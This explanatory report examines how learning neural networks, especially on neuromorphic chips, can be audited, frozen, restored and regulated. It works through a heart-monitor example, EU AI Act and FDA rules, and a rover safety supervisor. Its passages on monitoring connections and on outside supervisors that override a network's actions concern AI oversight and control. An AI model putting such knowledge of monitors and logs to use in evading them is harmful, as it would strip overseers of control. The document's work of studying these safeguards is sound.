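An auditor might be able to read the network's memory. Pathway's *What emerges in trained BDH models* (2026) describes a "currency synapse", a connection that strengthens whenever the text mentions a currency and stays strong for some time afterwards. Pathway reports a *p*-value below 10⁻¹⁴ for its finding that individual connections represent single concepts. It suggests that users could monitor these connections during a decision to diagnose unexpected behaviour. It also reports that fewer neurons are active when the input is predictable.

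A *p*-value that small practically rules out a coincidence, even with 67 million possible connections among 8,192 neurons to choose from. But it doesn't show that the model uses the currency synapse when it translates a sentence about dollars. Someone could test this by holding that connection at zero and checking whether translations of sentences about money get worse while others stay the same. Pathway's account describes no such test. It also gives little information about how many other connections have a clear meaning, which an investigator would need to know before relying on a monitor.

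Outsiders who have tested the Dragon Hatchling design did not set out to check whether its connections are interpretable. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) describes a hobbyist's model with 25.3 million weights, trained on 100 million bytes of Polish text. It shows that people outside the original team can train the design. In an online discussion of *The Dragon Hatchling*, the team said it planned to publish code for its experiments on individual connections, which would make those experiments easier to check.

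### The same network on another chip

Dragon Hatchling has neurons, synapses and a learning rule from neuroscience, but Pathway trains it on GPUs, in a version designed for them. OpenAI's sparse models also ran on GPUs. These networks are easier to explain because of their weights and connections, and moving them to a neuromorphic chip would not change that. If a digital chip and a GPU compute the same spikes, as the first Loihi and its software emulator did in the test by Michaelis and colleagues, an explanation of the network's decision on one also applies to the other.

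An investigator might even prefer to use a GPU, because gradient attribution needs a backward pass, which most neuromorphic chips cannot easily perform, and Shapley values need many runs with different inputs. After an accident, it would be sensible to copy the weights and the recorded input off the robot and analyze the decision in a laboratory.

This is less reliable for an analogue chip, whose weights differ slightly from those in the file. Bitar and colleagues simulated hardware noise in their image networks and found that losing 20% of the spikes between layers severely reduced accuracy, while small shifts in timing did much less harm with some of the codes. When a decision is close to a threshold, a correct explanation of the network in the file might predict braking when the chip did not brake, and the investigator would have to explain that difference too.

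## Stopping, correcting and regulating devices that learn

Intervention, the last of the five abilities an audit needs, includes both stopping a device and correcting it. A hospital can take a faulty heart monitor off a patient long before anyone has explained the fault. To correct the monitors, engineers can work out a change once and copy it to every unit if the weights are digital and fixed, but one correction may not suit them all if each unit has learned something different.

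### What the certificate covers

Suppose a company sells 10,000 identical heart monitors, each running a small neural network that keeps learning what is normal for its wearer. On the first day they all have the same weights, so an assessor who tests one has in effect tested them all. A month later the networks all differ, and the assessor has seen none of them in their current form. A certificate can cover only the starting weights, the learning rule and any limits the manufacturer places on the learning.

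A very simple rule shows why testing the starting weights is not enough. Say the monitor keeps a baseline *b*, its estimate of the wearer's normal resting heart rate, and updates it each day from that day's rate *x*:

Δ*b* = 0.1(*x* − *b*)

The monitor raises an alarm when the day's rate is more than 20 beats a minute above the baseline. A sudden jump from 60 to 90 sets it off at once. But if an illness pushes the rate from 60 to 90 steadily over 70 days, the baseline follows about four beats behind, so the alarm never sounds.

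| Learning | Baseline on day 70 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 60 | Day 47 |
| On, no limit | 86 | Never |
| On, at most 5 beats from the starting value | 65 | Day 59 |

An assessor could have checked every number in the new monitor without finding this fault, because it comes from the learning rule and the order in which the data arrived. The same fault would occur on a spiking chip or a ten-year-old phone. Letting the monitor adapt, even within the limit of five beats, delays the alarm by 12 days.

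### Finding the same fault in other units

Suppose one monitor misses a dangerous heart rhythm, and a recording of the rhythm survives. The investigator can play it to a new monitor with factory weights. If the new monitor also misses the rhythm, all 10,000 started out with the fault. If it raises the alarm, the first monitor must have changed since it left the factory, through learning or damage. On a digital chip, a replay from an earlier snapshot can show whether learning or damage caused the change.

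If the cause was a bad batch of memory chips, serial numbers will identify the other affected monitors. They will not help if the cause was learning, because the fault then depends on the data each monitor has learned from. The company could send the recording to every monitor, run it with learning switched off, and collect only the answers, so that no patient's data leave the device. Testing a sample would be quicker but would not show which patients are at risk. If 300 randomly chosen monitors all pass, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the fleet would fail, but 1% of the fleet is 100 patients.

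A monitor that has learned one person's heartbeat may raise the alarm at anyone else's simply because it is unfamiliar. A better test would add the dangerous rhythm to a recording of the wearer's own normal heartbeat.

Analogue monitors would need individual testing even if they never learned, since each has its own errors.

### Freezing, restoring and switching off

Freezing a digital monitor means switching off its learning rule while everything else keeps running. On a phase-change chip, the weights would still drift. Either way, freezing preserves any fault the monitor has already learned.

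Restoring an earlier copy removes the fault only if the copy is old enough. In the example of the slow illness, the baseline was already 83 on day 63, so a copy from that day is nearly as bad as one from day 70. The company would have to go back about ten weeks, and the monitor would lose everything useful it had learned since. Keeping old copies takes little storage. If 100,000 one-byte weights can change in each monitor, daily copies from all 10,000 monitors add up to 365 gigabytes a year.

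Correcting the network without losing what each monitor has learned is harder. On BrainChip's AKD1000, only the last layer learns. If the company replaced the fixed layers beneath it with better ones, their outputs would change, and the learned layer would probably produce errors. Each monitor would have to start learning again, or retrain from its old recordings if it had kept them.

A flat battery can also undo learning, because a monitor that keeps its learned weights only in SRAM will restart with factory weights. The wearer may not notice, and the lost weights can no longer be examined. Designers can save the weights to flash memory, but the least durable flash lasts only about 10,000 rewrites, so hourly saves to the same cells would wear them out in 14 months. Saving daily would avoid that and lose at most a day's learning.

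Phase-change and resistive devices keep their weights without power. That protects the evidence, but switching the monitor off and on does not clear a fault, and a returned monitor still holds what it learned from its last wearer. To restore an old version, the company needs a digital copy, and writing it back introduces new programming errors, so the company would have to test the monitor again.

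| Problem | Cause | Does an ordinary processor that learns have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Units differ after a month | Learning | Yes |
| A slow illness comes to seem normal | Learning | Yes |
| New layers do not fit the learned one | Learning | Yes |
| Units differ on the first day | Analogue circuits | No |
| A restored copy is inexact | Analogue circuits | No |
| A restart erases what the unit learned | Memory that needs power | Yes, unless it saves copies |
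| A restart does not clear a fault | Memory that keeps its contents | Yes, if it saves copies |

### What European and American rules require

The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk according to their use, whatever chip they run on. Medical devices with AI are generally high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess them. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing that also covers diagnostic tests (IVDs), reports that lawmakers kept these devices in the high-risk class when they amended the Act this year. The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for certain stand-alone uses, such as assessing job candidates.

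The Act explicitly provides for systems that learn. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Manufacturers need a new assessment only after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under the assessment rules reprinted in RGPD's *Article 43*, changes to a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the manufacturer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the first assessment must have covered these changes.

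The heart monitor's manufacturer could declare that the baseline may move by up to five beats. An assessor can test that by feeding the monitor the worst sequences of data the limit allows, but can't test a declaration that the monitor "adapts to its wearer". Article 43 sets no numerical standard, so regulators will have to decide how exact a declaration must be. That decision gets harder when one learning device feeds data to another. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, includes a case about modifying an AI medical device that works with other AI systems.

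Three other articles affect the monitor directly. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that might lead to a substantial modification. A log of when learning ran, which weights were in use and how the monitor did on its tests would plausibly be enough, since the article does not require a record of every weight or spike.

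The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to override it or halt it "in a safe state". A warehouse robot is usually safe when it stands still, but a heart monitor that halts no longer monitors the patient. The monitor's safe state is more likely to involve turning off learning, restoring the factory weights and alerting the clinic. This requires keeping the factory weights on the device, in memory that learning cannot overwrite.

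The European Commission's *Article 15* requires manufacturers to declare a system's accuracy and keep its performance consistent throughout its life. An average across all devices could hide a breach. Suppose 10,000 heart monitors each detect 95% of dangerous rhythms when new. A year later, 9,800 of them detect 97% and the other 200 detect 70%. The average has risen to about 96.5%, but 200 patients are wearing a much worse device than the instructions describe.

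The same article requires manufacturers of learning systems to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The monitor would have such a loop if doctors labelled only the recordings that had set off an alarm, because it would learn from its false alarms but not from the rhythms it had missed. Doctors could reduce the problem by also labelling a random sample of recordings.

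The amended Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its requirements take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Learning that was planned by the manufacturer from the start seems unlikely to count as a significant design change. Monitors sold in July 2028 could therefore keep learning for years without meeting the Act's requirements, although medical-device law would still apply to them.

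The warehouse robot comes under different rules even if it has the same chip. The 2026 regulation removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly, and required the Commission to write corresponding requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes a separate Commission proposal, from December 2025, to treat medical devices the same way. For now, manufacturers of medical devices go through a single procedure that covers both sets of rules, according to *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* from Team-NB, which represents the bodies that carry out these assessments.

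The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reached a similar solution for medical devices. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the plan should describe the changes, set out the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their impact. The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

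Validation is the difficult part for devices that learn on their own. A company can test one centrally developed update before sending it out, but it cannot test 10,000 different updates by hand every night, so the monitors would have to run the tests themselves.

### Do neuromorphic chips escape the law?

In February 2026, Kashif and colleagues argued that neuromorphic systems break three assumptions behind AI law: that regulators can judge a model by counting operations, inspect its weights, and separate its training data from its later use.

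The paper's list of binding laws was already partly out of date. It includes the US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, and Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which was only a bill and lapsed the same month when the government ended the parliamentary session. The argument therefore has to rest mainly on the EU's AI Act, which the paper treats as its main example of binding law.

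#### Counting operations

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Recital 111, this total covers computation used to improve the model before deployment, so running the model afterwards does not count. The NorthPole chip does not change the total because developers train its models on GPUs.

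The heart monitor's medical use brings it under the Act, regardless of how much computation it performs. It would also never get near a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each example, so a Loihi 2 chip that updated 120 million weights 1,000 times a second would need about 440,000 years to reach that threshold. All 10,000 monitors together would need about 44 years, even if each had such a chip and ran continuously at that rate.

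The count leaves out learning after deployment, so a general-purpose model could become much more capable in use and still stay below the threshold, though this applies equally to software on GPUs. The count is also harder to estimate accurately for spiking hardware. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the EU, presents two ways to estimate training compute, one based on the hardware and one on the number of parameters. The hardware method would need a new conversion for spiking chips, since a spike is not a fixed number of ordinary operations. The parameter method would still give an estimate, but it would include operations that the chip skipped. The Commission can adjust the threshold if such chips ever train large models, and Article 51 names hardware efficiency as a possible reason.

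Kashif's group proposes that regulators require makers of chips for small devices to publish the energy used per inference. The group compares about 0.0025 millijoules per handwritten digit, which it attributes to Loihi 2, with 10 to 30 millijoules on GPUs. The lower figure is Renner's result from the first Loihi, and it excludes idle power. A standard energy test would help buyers, but it would not measure risks such as a monitor missing a heart attack.

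#### Inspecting weights

Auditors can use all three common kinds of audit on a digital monitor that learns on-chip, although Kashif and colleagues write that on-chip learning makes audit and certification obsolete and that neuromorphic systems are hard to audit in any of the three ways. For a black-box audit, which tests a system from outside, an auditor can freeze the monitor and run any of the usual tests. For a white-box audit, the auditor can use readback to examine its weights and activity. An "outside-the-box" audit examines documents about a system's development, which a manufacturer can produce for any chip.

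The Act also does not require weights to stay the same, since Articles 15 and 43 both contain rules for systems that keep learning. The criticism does apply to a certificate that covers only the starting weights, because the certificate soon stops describing the network in use. It applies most strongly to chips that learn in analogue circuits, where weights cannot be read back precisely and a copy may behave differently from the original.

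#### Separating training data

The data objection is the strongest of the three. The Act sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data sets. A monitor that learns from its wearer takes in data that nobody has checked, and consent gets complicated when the data come from an uncontrolled environment. A microphone that learned continuously, for example, would pick up visitors who had not consented.

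These problems come from learning in use, so a phone keyboard that trains on what its owner types has them, while SynSense's Speck, a spiking chip with fixed weights, does not. Some of the usual criteria also fit personal devices badly. For example, the data used to train the monitor's factory weights should represent all kinds of patients, but the later data come from one person because the monitor is meant to learn about them.

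Keeping the data would help an audit. A single-channel heart recording with 250 two-byte samples a second takes up 43 megabytes a day, or about 16 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory card. But the device would contain a year of its wearer's medical history. If the wearer asked the company to delete a recording, erasing the file would not remove its effect on the weights. To do that, the company would have to restore a snapshot from before the recording and repeat all later learning without it.

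Kashif and colleagues also suggest classifying systems by whether their weights are static, change through continuous learning or change through analogue effects. This is more useful than a rule for "neuromorphic" systems. Such a rule would treat NorthPole and a learning memristor chip alike and would not cover the phone keyboard. EU law already makes a similar distinction. Bodies that assess high-risk AI must now state which types they are competent to assess, and the 2026 regulation gives systems that "learn from their environment" a separate code, whatever hardware they use.

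### Building the safeguards in

One way to control a learning network is to put a simple, fixed program between it and the outside world. *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications* (Kaczmarek, 2026) describes such a program for a simulated moon rover. A spiking network with about 1.2 million connections runs on a BrainChip Akida processor and proposes each action. A supervisor on an ordinary microcontroller checks the proposal against human-written rules, such as a top speed of 0.5 metres a second and at least two seconds to any predicted collision. If the action would break a rule, the supervisor substitutes a safe one, normally stopping, and keeps control for at least two seconds.

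The supervisor has only five states and twelve transitions, so Kaczmarek could verify exhaustively that it always ends up in a safe state, which nobody could do for the network. The supervisor takes less than half a millisecond per check in 99% of cases. The network adds and removes neurons and connections only during set adaptation phases, which also keeps learning out of normal operation.

In tests that combined radiation faults, failing sensors and an attack on the rover's laser scanner, the system completed 92% of its missions, compared with 43% for a basic spiking network. The system also had several other defences, so this difference does not show how much the supervisor contributed. The supervisor stepped in every time the rover broke a safety rule but, as with the sample of 300 monitors, 300 trials without a missed violation cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 1%. Kaczmarek did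 not test attacks on the supervisor or its log.

Each intervention produces a log entry with the time, the rule, the state of the system, the rejected action and its replacement. A fingerprint links each entry to the one before, so changing an old entry would break the chain. The device periodically signs the latest fingerprint and exports it. The log is strong evidence of what the supervisor did, but it covers only interventions. A heart monitor that failed to raise an alarm would leave no entry unless some rule required the alarm.

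Kaczmarek also tested whether explanations help people to oversee such a system. Ninety participants diagnosed faults from simulated telemetry. They were right 61.2% of the time without explanations and 88.5% when shown maps of the signals that had most influenced the network. Their trust rose from 2.8 to 4.5 on a five-point scale. Better diagnosis should lead to better interventions, but higher trust helps only if people still notice when the system is wrong. Article 14 mentions the danger of relying too much on a machine's output.

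The other safeguards are also independent of the type of chip.

| Safeguard | Needs neuromorphic hardware? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Learning only at set times | No | The device adapts late |
| Learning in a copy that must pass a test | No | Needs extra memory |
| Signed snapshots of the weights | No, and less exact on analogue chips | Identify the weights but not their quality |
| Limits on change | No | Small changes can add up |
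| Logging in protected hardware | No | Relies on the chip's maker |
| Outside supervisor | No | Catches only what its rules describe |
| Fixed energy ceiling | No | Could stop a device when it is most needed |

Learning in a copy would suit the heart monitor well. During the day, the monitor would keep using its current weights while a second set learned. At night, it would run both sets on the same test recordings and adopt the new one only if it caught every dangerous rhythm that the old one caught. A signed snapshot of each adopted set would let an investigator later determine which weights were in use and whether anyone had altered the file.

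Even if the change to each weight is limited, small changes can add up to a large change in output. If a unit has 1,000 inputs of 1 and every weight rises by 0.01, its output rises by 10. Limiting how far the monitor's answers to test recordings may change controls its behaviour more directly, but covers only the kinds of case in the test.

Kashif and colleagues propose protected areas of the chip for audit logs and energy ceilings built into the hardware. Other software on the device could not alter a protected log undetected, so the log would be more trustworthy than a file in ordinary memory. Phones and computers already have such protected areas. An energy ceiling would limit how much a device could compute, but a heart monitor needs its computing power most when the patient's heart is behaving abnormally.

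A supervisor for the heart monitor might raise the alarm at any resting rate above 130, regardless of what the network had learned. This would catch many sudden emergencies, but not a gradual rise from 60 to 90. A patient whose rate crept up that way would depend on the five-beat limit on the baseline.
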